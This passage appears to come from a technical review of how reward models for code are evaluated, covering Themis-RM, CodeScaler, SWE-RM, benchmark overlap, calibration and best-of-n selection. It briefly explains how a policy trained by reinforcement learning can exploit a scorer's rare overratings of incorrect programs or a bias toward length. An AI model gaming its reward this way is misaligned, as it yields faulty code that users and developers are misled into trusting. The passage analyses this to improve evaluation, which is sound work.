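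Removing general preference training as well lowered the score by another 2.1 points. The drop in correctness may be due to the missing retrieval pairs, which could teach the network to check whether an answer fits the request. Paul and colleagues didn't test the added terms without this stage, so the stage's benefit might be smaller with the full loss.

Both effects are larger than the sampling error on a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs, but the training data probably matters more than either. The version with the most components removed was trained only on code pairs with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, and it still beat the best model from outside the project, which averaged 81.19%.

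### Why a lower loss can produce a worse scorer

A scorer can lower its loss while ranking fewer pairs correctly. Suppose one scorer ranks ten pairs correctly, each with a gap of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.474. A second scorer ranks nine pairs correctly, each with a gap of 4, and ranks the tenth incorrectly with a gap of 2. Its average loss is 0.229, because the large gaps on the nine correct pairs more than offset the mistake. If only the tenth pair resembles the policy's programs, the second scorer is the worse choice despite its lower loss.

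Even a scorer with few ranking errors can be a poor reward, because its training loss is an average over a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest. Suppose a scorer overrates a certain kind of incorrect program by 10 points, and the mistake affects one training pair in 10,000. That pair has a loss of about 10, so it adds only 0.001 to the average. But if the policy writes such a program, it receives an unusually high reward and becomes more likely to write another, and programs of this kind could eventually make up most of its output.

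Theorists describe this problem in terms of *regret*, the difference in performance between the resulting policy and the best possible one. Paul and colleagues cite theoretical work by Fluri and colleagues (2025) for the claim that a reward model's training loss predicts regret poorly, and conclude that developers need demanding tests of the finished scorer. Accuracy on new preference pairs is a better guide than training loss, but it is an average over a fixed set and can miss the mistakes that a policy would exploit. Paul and colleagues therefore also have their scorers rank lists of 40 programs and judge pairs deliberately altered to mislead them.

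## How accurately the scores track correctness

Researchers test a trained reward model on programs whose quality they already know, because a low training loss doesn't guarantee accurate scores. The results depend on which programs they choose and how they measure agreement between the scores and that quality, and can range from excellent to poor for the same model when only the measure changes.

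### Four measures on six programs

Suppose a task has ten tests and six candidate programs. Three of the programs, P, Q and R, pass every test, so they count as correct. Two scorers rate each program from 0 to 1.

| Program | Tests passed | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Q | 10 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| R | 10 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| S | 8 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| T | 4 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
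| U | 0 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

*Preference accuracy* compares each correct program with each incorrect one, so three of each form nine pairs. Each scorer gets one pair wrong: Scorer 1 ranks S above R, and Scorer 2 ranks U above R. Both have an accuracy of 8/9, or 88.9%.

For a single task, *AUC* is the same calculation, except that a tie counts as half. Both scorers therefore have an AUC of 0.889. But researchers often pool programs from many tasks, and AUC then also compares correct programs for one task with incorrect programs for another.

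*Rank correlation* covers the whole order, including the order of the incorrect programs. Venkatkrishna and colleagues use a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

```
tau = (C − D) / √((C + D + Ts)(C + D + Tt))
```

C is the number of pairs that the scorer and the tests rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. Ts is the number of pairs that tie only in their scores, and Tt is the number that tie only in their test results. The six programs form 15 pairs, three of which tie on tests because P, Q and R pass every test. Scorer 1 has 11 pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so its tau is 10/√(12 × 15), or 0.75. Scorer 2 puts S, T and U in reverse order, which leaves it with eight pairs right, four wrong and a tau of 0.30.

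To calculate *expected calibration error* (ECE), researchers group programs with similar scores, find the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct programs, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Two groups, split at a score of 0.5, are enough for the six programs here. Scorer 1 puts four programs above 0.5. Their average score is 0.75 and three of the four are correct, so the gap is zero. The other two average 0.2 and neither is correct, so their gap is 0.2 and the weighted average is an ECE of 0.067. Scorer 2 puts all six above 0.5 with an average of 0.95, but only half are correct, so its ECE is 0.45.

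Both scorers rank P highest, so either works for choosing the single best program. Accepting every program scored above 0.5, however, lets through one faulty program with Scorer 1 and three with Scorer 2. A low ECE doesn't show that a scorer can tell correct programs from faulty ones, since a scorer that gave all six programs 0.5 would have an ECE of zero.

### Correctness results on Themis's benchmark

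Themis-CodeRewardBench is the broadest published test of code reward models. Paul and colleagues assembled its roughly 8,900 pairs from 13 datasets, with programs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. A little over half of the pairs concern correctness. The table gives preference accuracy on those pairs, in per cent.

| Source of the pairs | Number | Themis-RM-32B | Themis-RM-8B | CodeScaler-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | AceCodeRM-7B |
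|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correctness pairs | about 4,780 | 94.27 | 91.75 | 87.42 | 87.25 | 82.48 |
| RunBugRun (contest programs and their repairs) | 2,430 | 91.98 | 89.51 | 85.60 | 84.86 | 80.70 |
| GitHub commits | about 820 | 93.21 | 89.33 | 75.88 | 77.45 | 65.09 |
| DebugEval (buggy and fixed contest-style solutions) | 724 | 98.34 | 97.24 | 97.51 | 97.51 | 95.86 |
| HumanEvalPack (bugs inserted by hand) | 628 | 99.84 | 98.57 | 99.04 | 98.89 | 96.18 |
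| MDEval (bugs modelled on GitHub code) | 134 | 95.52 | 94.03 | 94.78 | 94.78 | 91.79 |
| MBPP+Fix Hard (nearly correct programs) | 37 | 89.19 | 62.16 | 43.24 | 37.84 | 59.46 |

Accuracy differs widely between sources, which the overall figures don't show. HumanEvalPack, a staple of earlier benchmarks, is now so easy that these models score almost the same on it. The models from outside the project do much worse on commits. AceCodeRM drops to 65%, 15 points above guessing, and CodeScaler falls almost 12 points below its own average. Both learned mostly from short programs with a precise task, while a commit changes a file in a real project.

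Some of the drop could also come from the labels, since no test confirms that a commit's newer version works better. Themis-RM-32B's scores match 93% of these labels, so the labels follow a learnable pattern. But the model trained on commits labelled by the same procedure, so it may have partly learned the procedure's biases.

The nearly correct programs pass most but not all of their tests. CodeScaler ranked 16 of the 37 pairs correctly, Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked 14, and AceCodeRM ranked 22. Random guessing would usually get between 13 and 24 right, so none of the three did clearly better than chance. Themis-RM-32B ranked 33 correctly, too many to plausibly be luck.

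The 37 pairs, all in Python, are too few to rank the models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an older model that scores only 57% on correctness overall, got 29 of them right. UltraRM-13b got 6, far below chance. Because it almost never gives ties, it must have scored the faulty program higher in most pairs. The faulty programs in this set may therefore share some superficial trait that raises some models' scores and lowers others'.

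### Overlap between the training data and the benchmark

Paul and colleagues built both the benchmark and the training data for Themis-RM, mining commits for both in nearly the same way. To limit overlap, they took the benchmark's commits from June 2019 to January 2021 and the training commits from before March 2019, and no project appears in both sets. They also removed any training example whose prompt shared 13 consecutive words or symbols with a benchmark prompt.

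These precautions keep Themis-RM from being tested on the same commits it trained on. The training and test commits still aren't independent, because both sets went through the same selection steps and their requests were generated with the same prompt template. The separation by project and date also applies only to commits. Half the correctness pairs come from RunBugRun, whose official training split is part of Themis-RM's training data. The underlying Qwen3 models were probably also trained on a lot of public GitHub code from the benchmark's period, though the same is likely true of many competing models.

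Themis-RM-8B's advantage over CodeScaler-8B, a model of the same size, seems to depend largely on how similar the test pairs are to Themis's training data. Themis ranks about 207 more correctness pairs correctly. About 111 of these are commits and 95 come from RunBugRun, and both sources closely resemble that data. On DebugEval, HumanEvalPack and MDEval together, CodeScaler ranks about 6 more of the 1,486 pairs correctly.

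Scores on those three sets are already so high that a better model could raise them only slightly, and CodeScaler may have its own advantage on DebugEval, since both DebugEval and CodeScaler's training data include problems from LiveCodeBench. The safest conclusion is that Themis-RM is much better at the kinds of comparison it trained on. That is useful for scoring similar commits, but it isn't evidence of a general 4-point lead in judging whether code works.

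### Results on general benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues report scores of 76.9% for CodeScaler-8B, 73.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and 66.9% for AceCodeRM-7B on the code portion of RM-Bench, a benchmark built around subtle errors and differences in style. The order is the same as on Themis's benchmark, but all three scores are at least ten points lower. Paul and colleagues describe RM-Bench's tasks as simple and dated, so the gap is more likely due to variations in style than to difficulty.

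RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, covers general tasks, so its total score is a poor guide to how well a reward model judges code. AceCodeRM-32B scores 67.98% on it and Athene-RM-70B, a general-purpose reward model, scores 68.76%, but on Themis's correctness pairs they score 73.67% and 87.69%, respectively.

### Why pair accuracy can mislead

In practice, a scorer usually rates several programs that a language model wrote independently. Paul and colleagues tested reward models this way on contest problems, each with 40 model-written programs in C++, Java or Python. They ran every program on its tests and compared the results with the reward models' rankings. Hits@10 measures how well a model places fully correct programs in its top ten, and the rank correlation uses all 40. The last two columns are for C++.

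| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Hits@10 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.27% | 97.65% | 0.51 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.69% | 24.88% | −0.06 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.42% | 94.65% | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 87.25% | 91.45% | 0.38 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.48% | 34.21% | −0.04 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.00% | 84.65% | 0.18 |

Athene-RM-70B has slightly better pair accuracy than CodeScaler and Skywork-Reward-V2, but its ranking of the 40 programs is little better than chance. A random order would put a single correct program in the top ten 25% of the time, and Athene-RM does no better. Its rank correlation is also weak, at −0.02 in Java and 0.13 in Python. The smallest Themis-RM has the lowest pair accuracy in the table but ranks the programs far better than Athene-RM.

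A likely reason is that most correctness pairs contain a faulty program and its repair. The two have nearly the same layout, names and comments, so the effect of those features on the scores cancels out. Suppose a scorer gives correct programs one extra point and adds a style bonus that varies between programs with a standard deviation of five points. It ranks every pair correctly when the two programs share the same style, but it is right only about 56% of the time when they come from separate attempts, because the difference in style bonus usually outweighs the extra point.

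CodeScaler is a second example of how pair accuracy can miss improvements. It is a further-trained version of Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, and the extra training improved its accuracy on Themis's benchmark by only 8 correctness pairs out of about 4,780. But its rank correlation on the C++ lists rose from 0.38 to 0.44, and it became a much better reward for training a policy.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust preference accuracy. Paul and colleagues chose it for their benchmark partly because earlier work had found it correlates strongly with the results of policy training. Venkatkrishna and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, consider it only weakly predictive. They object that it ignores how far apart the scores are, how well a scorer handles nearly correct programs, and whether the test still resembles the policy's output once training has changed the policy. They prefer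 accuracy on longer lists, but note that even this has only a weak positive correlation with best-of-n results. The Athene-RM result supports their caution.

A correlation of 0.51 in the list results may be closer to the maximum than it looks, because many programs tie on their tests. If 20 programs passed every test and 20 failed every test, a scorer that ranked all the correct ones first but never gave a tie would have a Kendall's tau of only 0.72. AceCodeRM's correlation of −0.04 is also hard to reconcile with the clear improvements its developers saw when they used it to choose among 32 programs. Its usefulness evidently varies a good deal with the problems and the models that write the programs.

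### AUC and calibration in practice

Zhu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.879 for CodeScaler. Correct programs scored 10.94 on average and incorrect ones 3.77, a difference of 1.71 standard deviations. Two normal distributions that far apart would have an AUC of about 0.89, so this difference is not separate evidence of CodeScaler's quality.

The programs in this test came from Qwen3-8B-Base as it trained on DeepCoder. CodeScaler's preference pairs came from the same policy and the same set of problems, and the description of the test mentions no held-out portion. CodeScaler probably trained on many of these programs, and it went through its training data three times, so its AUC could be noticeably lower on new problems.

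CodeScaler's top choice among eight programs for the same problem was correct 79.8% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random choice would have been correct, because the scorer's choice makes no difference when all eight programs work or none do.

Zhu and colleagues also call the scores "well-calibrated", but their evidence is about how well the scores rank programs and separate correct ones from incorrect ones. They don't report expected calibration error, and applying a sigmoid to the average incorrect program's score of 3.77 would give a 98% chance of being correct.

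For repository tasks, Shum and colleagues tested SWE-RM and two earlier scorers on attempts by Flash and Max at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Scorer | AUC, Flash | ECE, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym verifier | 0.776 | 0.223 | 0.752 | 0.283 |
| DeepSWE verifier | 0.758 | 0.124 | 0.740 | 0.139 |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 0.768 | 0.047 |

SWE-RM's AUC is barely higher than that of the SWE-Gym verifier, the older 32-billion-parameter scorer whose choices did worse than Max without any selection. But SWE-RM is much better calibrated. Its scores for Max differ from the observed success rate by about 5 percentage points on average, while the older scorer's differ by 28. As in the six-program example, the AUCs are similar and the ECEs are very different. The AUC comparison may not be entirely fair, though. If the older scorer couldn't read the longest trajectories,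 its AUC might cover fewer and easier cases.

CodeScaler's 0.879 and SWE-RM's 0.768 don't show that CodeScaler is more accurate, because the two models were tested on different material. CodeScaler scored short contest solutions, probably including some from its own training data, while SWE-RM scored long records of work on tasks from a separate benchmark. SWE-RM's training data did include other attempts by the same agents, Flash and Max. The correctness labels also differ, since DeepCoder's tests come with official solutions that pass them, while SWE-bench Verified uses tests from real bug fixes.

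When tasks are pooled, a scorer can get a high AUC by separating easy tasks from hard ones. The imaginary scorer from the discussion of cross-entropy, which gave 0.9 to every program on an easy task and 0.1 to every program on a hard one, would have an AUC of 0.90 and an ECE of zero. Both are better than SWE-RM's, yet that scorer couldn't choose between two attempts at the same task. SWE-RM can, since its choices raised Max's success rate, but its AUC doesn't show how much of its skill lies in comparing attempts at the same task. An average of the AUCs within each task would show this.

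### When the labels are wrong

In most of these studies, "correct" means that a program passed its tests, so errors in the tests affect every measure. Venkatkrishna and colleagues were unusually careful about test quality. They kept a contest problem only if it had at least five tests, and if those tests accepted more than 90% of the correct solutions people had submitted and rejected more than 90% of the incorrect ones.

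Even with this filter, labels can be unreliable when correct programs are rare. Suppose a set of tests only just meets both limits and 20 of a policy's 100 programs are correct. The tests would pass 18 of the correct programs and 8 of the incorrect ones, so almost a third of the programs labelled correct would be wrong. If 50 of the 100 were correct, the share would fall to a tenth. Labels are therefore least reliable on problems that the policy rarely solves, although most of the tests that passed the filter are presumably better than the minimum.

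SWE-RM's results depend on the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and a 2026 OpenAI audit found that some of these tests reject correct solutions. Suppose that 60 of 100 attempts are correct, but faulty tests fail 6 of those 60. A perfect scorer would give 1 to the 60 correct attempts and 0 to the rest. Its AUC against the test results would be 0.93 and its ECE would be 0.06, which is worse than SWE-RM's 0.047. A scorer that had learned to predict the faulty tests' results would have an AUC of 1 and an ECE of 0, even though it would give 0 to 6 correct attempts.

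## Scoring efficiency, readability and security

A program can pass every test and still be slow, hard to change or open to attack. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve the speed, maintainability and security of model-written code. The background evidence includes BaxBench, a set of server programming tasks on which simulated attacks broke into about half of the programs that worked correctly. Training a scorer only on test results gives it no basis for ranking the programs that withstood the attacks above those that didn't. The scorer also needs security labels, which are harder to get than test results.

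### What counts as the better program

Speed can be measured, but the measurements are noisy and depend on the input. Adding up the numbers from 1 to n takes about as long as calculating n(n + 1)/2 when n is 3, but far longer when n is 10 million. Different measures of speed can also give conflicting results. When Kadam re-ran published techniques for making code more efficient, about half shortened the running time without reducing the number of instructions the processor executed.

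Most of the speed pairs in Themis's benchmark are slow and fast solutions to the same contest problem. An emulator, software that imitates a processor and gives repeatable timings, confirmed which program was faster in 460 of them. Paul and colleagues took training pairs from two large collections only if one program was at least five times as efficient as the other. Timing noise is very unlikely to reverse a label when the gap is that large. But a developer may care about a 20% difference, which these pairs don't train the scorer to detect.

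Memory use has the same measurement problems, plus another in Python and Java, which free unused memory automatically at moments the programmer doesn't fully control. Themis mostly avoids measuring it. All the memory pairs in the benchmark come from GitHub commits, and the label usually means that a programmer set out to reduce memory use and that several language models agreed the change did so. The models judged each change by reading the code, rating it from 1 to 5 on whether it improved memory use and was specific to that goal. Their instructions warned that the commit message might be inaccurate, so the label doesn't rest on the message alone.

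Maintainability has no agreed unit of measurement. Developers can use a *static analyzer*, which checks source code against known patterns without running it, to count problems, but a lower count doesn't always mean better code. In Kadam's experiments, repeatedly revising programs to fix the problems an analyzer reported reduced the number it found, but a language-model judge rated the revised code lower for every model tested. Themis again relies mainly on commits, and its search terms for maintainability included "refactor", "dead code" and "pep8" (a Python style guide).

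Security is difficult to score because tests usually cover the inputs a programmer expects, while an attacker looks for unexpected ones. Even a thousand failed attacks don't prove that a program is secure. Static analyzers help with common mistakes, but Paul and colleagues point out that they can't catch vulnerabilities that depend on other code or on information available only at run time. Themis therefore treats a program with a known vulnerability as worse than the version that fixes it. This label means only that the fixed version is safer in one respect, since it may have other vulnerabilities.

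| Quality | Test pairs | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1,309 | 859 pairs of slow and fast contest solutions, 212 pairs of model-written programs, 238 pairs from commits |
| Memory use | 289 | Commits meant to reduce memory use, 37 of them validated by people |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 1,371 commits meant to improve style, 128 fixes confirmed by a static analyzer |
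| Security | 991 | 769 commits meant to fix vulnerabilities, 173 programs with synthetic fixes, 49 pairs from other sources |

### Themis's results by quality

The table gives preference accuracy, in per cent. A scorer that guessed would get 50.

| Reward model | Speed | Memory use | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 84.95 | 95.16 | 87.59 | 94.55 |
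| Themis-RM-8B | 83.65 | 92.04 | 86.06 | 93.34 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 79.98 | 86.85 | 78.79 | 87.69 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 67.07 | 77.16 | 75.45 | 78.30 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 61.27 | 72.32 | 73.45 | 73.26 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 57.91 | 40.48 | 46.36 | 49.55 |

AceCodeRM-32B ranked 491 of the 991 security pairs correctly, about as many as random guessing would. Its accuracy on memory use is too far below 50% to be due to chance, so it must tend to give higher scores to programs that use more memory. Paul and colleagues conclude that existing reward models are largely unusable for qualities other than correctness. This is fair for AceCodeRM but too harsh for CodeScaler and Athene-RM, which rank about three-quarters of the readability and security pairs correctly, although both do worst on speed.

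Much of this is hard to see in the overall averages because more than half of the benchmark's pairs concern correctness. If all five qualities were weighted equally, CodeScaler-8B's average would fall from 79.1% to 73.5%, while Themis-RM-8B's would barely change.

Model size also matters less here than for correctness. Going from the smallest Themis-RM to the largest adds 17 points on correctness but only 5 on speed and 7 on security. The smallest version beats Athene-RM, which has more than 100 times as many parameters, on all four qualities. A small network may recognize many of the better programs by familiar signs, such as a cached result or an added check on user input, without working out how the programs behave.

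### How much similar data may explain

Those signs may be easier to learn when the training and test pairs come from the same kinds of source. In the benchmark, all the memory and readability pairs and more than three-quarters of the security pairs are linked to commits. Themis-RM trained on about 127,000 commit pairs selected in nearly the same way. The 859 contest pairs for speed all come from CodeNet, a large collection of contest submissions. Themis-RM trained on almost 17,000 other CodeNet pairs and on the training portions of both datasets that supplied the test pairs.

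Themis-RM-8B leads CodeScaler-8B by 22 points on speed, 20 on memory use, 13 on readability and 20 on security, compared with 4 on correctness. These larger leads must come partly from the training pairs about qualities other than correctness, and not only from familiarity with commits in general. A version of Themis-RM-8B trained only on correctness pairs, which include commits, scored 62.34% on readability and maintainability, below CodeScaler's 73.45%.

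Themis-RM's preferences may still partly reflect how Themis selected its pairs. For example, if the language models that judged the commits tended to favor shorter functions, Themis-RM could learn to prefer them too and score well whether or not they were easier to maintain. Ratings from programmers who had no part in selecting the pairs would help to distinguish a preference for readable code from one specific to the selection method. For now, the 86.06% score is best read as agreement with Themis's definition of readability.

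### When the faster program is harder to read

Each of these labels covers one quality, but every program can be judged on all of them. One example task is "Count the whole numbers from 1 to n that are divisible by 3 or 5."

```python
# Loop version
def count(n):
    return sum(1 for k in range(1, n + 1)
               if k % 3 == 0 or k % 5 == 0)

# Formula version
def count(n):
    return n // 3 + n // 5 - n // 15
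```

Both versions are correct and return 7 for n = 15. For n = 1 million, the loop checks a million numbers, while the formula does three divisions. But the loop follows the wording of the task, and a reader of the formula has to realize that it subtracts the multiples of 15 because it has counted them twice. If the task later includes numbers divisible by 7, the loop needs one more condition, while the formula grows from three terms to seven.

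Here are some invented scores out of 10, combined with two different weightings.

| Version | Speed | Readability | Equal weights | 20% speed, 80% readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Formula | 9 | 5 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

The weighting determines which version scores higher. If speed counts for 30%, both versions score 6.2, and so does a third program that is mediocre on both measures. A developer who sees only the 6.2 can't tell which of the three programs received it, or whether that program would suit a script that runs once a month or a function that runs a million times a second.

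A scorer trained without any instruction about quality also ends up with a weighting, though nobody chose it. Suppose the training data contain this pair twice, once with the formula labelled better for speed and once with the loop labelled better for readability. With m for the formula's score minus the loop's, the total Bradley–Terry loss is:

```
loss = −ln sigmoid(m) − ln sigmoid(−m)
```

The loss is lowest when m, the gap between the two scores, is 0, so training pushes the scorer to rate the two programs equally. If the data contained three speed labels for every readability label, the loss would be lowest when the scorer gave the formula a 75% chance of being better, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1. The weight of speed relative to readability would then depend on how many pairs of each kind the developer collected.

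Researchers rarely measure such trade-offs. Kadam found that only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality besides the one they were trying to improve.

### Telling the scorer what to judge

Themis-RM accepts scoring instructions, called *criteria prompts*, that remove the contradiction. An instruction such as "Judge only how fast the program runs" (an invented example) comes before the task, so it can affect everything the network computes about the program. The scorer can then match both labels by scoring the formula higher when the prompt specifies speed and the loop higher when it specifies readability.

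Paul and colleagues tested Themis-RM-8B with a prompt naming the relevant quality and with one listing all five qualities. They also trained a version without any criteria prompts. The table gives preference accuracy in per cent.

| Quality | Prompt names the quality | Prompt lists all five | Trained without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.78 | 88.16 | 87.88 |
| Correctness | 91.75 | 90.94 | 90.60 |
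| Speed | 83.65 | 81.13 | 80.83 |
| Memory use | 92.04 | 92.04 | 91.00 |
| Readability and maintainability | 86.06 | 82.52 | 82.05 |
| Security | 93.34 | 91.42 | 91.93 |

The first two columns come from the same network, so only the prompt explains the difference between them. With the quality named in the prompt, the scorer gets about 144 more pairs right out of nearly 8,900. Naming it helps most for readability and makes no difference for memory use. Listing all five qualities is barely better than training without prompts, which makes sense because the list doesn't identify which quality matters for the pair.

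These gains probably understate the value of criteria prompts. Paul and colleagues removed commits that had more than one purpose, so in most pairs one program is better in a single respect and similar in the others. If the only difference is a fixed memory leak, the right answer is the same under almost any instruction. The loop and the formula are harder to score because the right answer reverses when the instruction changes. A better test would score such pairs under both instructions and count how often the order changes correctly.

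Using separate prompts to score speed and readability doesn't make the two scores comparable. The training loss only compares programs under the same instruction, so a speed score of 4 and a readability score of 4 may not mean the same thing. A developer who adds them is giving each quality an unknown weight. It is safer to rank the candidates separately for each quality and look at where the rankings differ.

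### What one quality teaches about another

Paul and colleagues tested whether good code is a single trait, in which case a scorer trained on one quality would do well on the rest. They trained five versions of Themis-RM-8B, each on pairs for only one quality. The last two rows show the model made by merging those five, then the full model trained on everything.

| Training pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability and maintainability | Security |
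|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.31 | 58.76 | 70.11 | 62.34 | 75.58 |
| Speed only | 74.91 | 82.67 | 66.48 | 60.23 | 69.32 |
| Memory use only | 69.97 | 67.79 | 83.74 | 56.31 | 68.72 |
| Readability only | 76.56 | 60.19 | 70.61 | 71.11 | 67.71 |
| Security only | 78.67 | 60.09 | 73.12 | 58.77 | 87.32 |
| Merged | 83.58 | 70.03 | 73.18 | 62.36 | 78.41 |
| All five together | 91.75 | 83.65 | 92.04 | 86.06 | 93.34 |

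Every version of the reward model beats chance on every quality, so the qualities are related to some extent. Correctness training carries over fairly well to security, perhaps because a vulnerability is often also a bug. It carries over worst to speed. Slow and fast programs can both pass their tests, so correctness labels do little to distinguish them.

Paul and colleagues conclude that correctness training transfers better to the other qualities than the reverse. The raw accuracies don't show this, since the correctness-only model averages 66.7% on the other four qualities, while the four models trained on those qualities average 75.0% on correctness. Correctness pairs may be easier, because many models with no special training on them also do well. That makes it hard to say which direction of transfer is stronger.

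Readability scoring improves the most when the model is trained on pairs from every subject. The model trained only on readability pairs scores 71.11% on readability, and the full model scores 86.06%. Training on the other pairs may help the model identify what a change does, and therefore whether it made the code clearer. But the full model was also trained on far more data, which could also explain the gain. A fair test would train both models on the same number of pairs.

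Merging the five models avoids training on all the data again, but the merged model averages only 77.07%. On each quality, it does 7 to 13 points worse than the model trained for that quality. Using the five models separately, each for its own quality, would average about 85%, so merging itself causes most of the loss, perhaps because of the mismatched score scales mentioned earlier. Training a single model with criteria prompts is simpler to use and more accurate.

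### Human votes and the program's output

Unlike commits, which record what programmers wanted to improve, votes record which program someone preferred after trying both, and they reflect every quality the voter noticed. Zhuo and colleagues released BigCodeReward, the vote-prediction test described earlier, in October 2025. They built it from about 4,700 votes on their BigCodeArena website. A judge can choose program A, program B or a tie, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Accuracies on BigCodeReward are therefore not comparable with Themis's.

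The table shows the percentage of the time that four of the judges matched the vote, first when given only the code and then when also given its output, error messages and screenshots.

| Type of task | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web design | 57.7 → 65.0 | 59.1 → 62.4 | 61.6 → 65.8 | 60.0 → 42.9 |
| Games | 57.3 → 65.4 | 58.1 → 66.2 | 58.8 → 68.8 | 60.0 → 47.0 |
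| Creative coding | 67.1 → 72.1 | 64.5 → 67.4 | 67.1 → 71.6 | 65.5 → 45.0 |
| Diagrams | 55.7 → 69.8 | 55.0 → 71.8 | 56.4 → 76.5 | 49.7 → 39.2 |
| Scientific computing | 53.3 → 63.0 | 52.7 → 59.9 | 57.4 → 63.7 | 54.8 → 46.6 |
| Problem solving | 43.8 → 57.5 | 52.0 → 57.9 | 52.2 → 63.1 | 50.7 → 54.5 |
| Overall | 54.6 → 63.8 | 56.7 → 62.3 | 58.7 → 66.2 | 57.3 → 46.8 |

Diagrams show the largest gains, though they account for only about 150 votes. The code for a diagram typically lists boxes and arrows, and other software decides where to put them, so a reader can't easily tell whether the labels will overlap. Web pages have a similar problem. In one example, two programs for an image gallery both looked reasonable as code, but only one produced a working, attractive grid.

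A program's output can also reveal problems unrelated to appearance, such as a crash or a wrong answer. Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains for problem solving as smaller, but their figures show that 14 of the 15 judges gained more on problem solving than on web design.

The two InternVL3 models, which got worse overall, also improved on problem solving. Output for those tasks is more often text, so the models may have had trouble with the screenshots in particular.

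Some of the improvement may come from differences in the judges' instructions. Judges without the output were told to focus only on the code's quality, structure and theoretical correctness, while the voters had seen the programs run. A judge that followed this instruction could prefer the cleaner code when a voter preferred the better-looking page. Giving both groups the same criteria would isolate the effect of the output.

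Even with the output, the best judge matched only 66.2% of the votes. Two experienced programmers who re-judged 470 of the comparisons matched 80.4% and 86.0%, so disagreement between people explains only part of the shortfall. The judges also saw only the initial screenshot, while people could click the buttons and play the games.

The votes are also limited as labels. In 72% of the recorded sessions with a visual interface, the visitor interacted with the program for 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to notice a broken page, but not to find a security hole or learn whether the code would be easy to change. Voters could optionally rate efficiency and maintainability separately, but BigCodeReward tests judges only on the overall choice. The scores of a model trained on that choice would mostly reflect what a visitor can see.

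## Selecting the best of several programs

Best-of-n selection is the simplest use of a reward model because it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n programs with enough randomness that they differ, the reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring program becomes the answer.

### The floor and the ceiling

A random choice among the candidates would solve about as many tasks as a single attempt, a rate called pass@1. A perfect choice would solve every task with at least one correct candidate, a rate called pass@n. The agent that Jain and colleagues trained had a pass@1 of 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified and a pass@26 of 64.4%. All 26 attempts failed on the remaining 35.6% of tasks, so no selection method could have helped there.

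If each attempt at a task independently has a chance p of being correct, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the upper limit on how often selection can succeed, and Ma and colleagues use the formula to decide how much computation each problem should get. When p is 10%, the limit is 57% with 8 attempts and 97% with 32. When p is 1%, it is 8% with 8 attempts and 28% with 32. Hard tasks therefore need many candidates, and a correct program must outscore a larger number of incorrect ones.

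### How errors accumulate

Zhu and colleagues found that CodeScaler scores correct programs 1.71 standard deviations higher than incorrect ones on average. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. A correct program then scores higher than one incorrect program with probability Φ(1.71/√2), or 89%, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

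To be selected, a lone correct program has to beat all n − 1 incorrect ones:

```
P(ranks first) = ∫ φ(x − 1.71) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx
```

Here x is the correct program's score, measured in standard deviations above the mean score of incorrect programs, and φ is the normal density. Φ(x) is the chance that one incorrect program scores below x, and Φ(x) raised to the power n − 1 is the chance that all n − 1 incorrect programs do. The integral is 62% for 8 candidates and 38% for 32.

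If a reward model scores a correct program above an incorrect one 89% of the time, its chance of picking the only correct program among 8 candidates is higher than the roughly 43% obtained by multiplying the probabilities of the seven comparisons. That calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, but they all involve the same correct program. If it scores above one incorrect program, it probably has a high score and will probably score above the others too.

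More candidates can still help because some of the added programs may be correct. In the last two columns of this table, each program is assumed to have a one-in-eight chance of being correct.

| Candidates | Lone correct program ranks first | At least one program is correct | Top-scoring program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 23% | 21% |
| 8 | 62% | 66% | 47% |
| 32 | 38% | 99% | 75% |

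With 32 candidates, about four are correct on average, and the scorer needs to rank only one of them first. The success rate rises from 47% to 75%, even though the scorer is no better at comparing two programs. But the gap between its success rate and that of a perfect scorer also grows, from 19 to 24 percentage points.

All these figures assume that the scores are independent once we know which programs are correct, but a policy often repeats the same mistake. If seven incorrect programs were near copies with almost the same score, the correct program would score highest about 89% of the time, roughly as if there were only one incorrect program. The 1.71 gap also comes from programs for many different problems, and the gap within a single problem could be larger or smaller.

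The normal distribution may also understate how often an incorrect program gets a very high score. Zhu and colleagues examined 347 groups in which CodeScaler's top choice was wrong although the group contained a correct program. The wrong choices were 28% longer than CodeScaler's correct top choices and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. Harder problems may need longer programs, which could explain some of the difference. But if CodeScaler does favour length, it is most likely to overrate the long incorrect programs in a large group.

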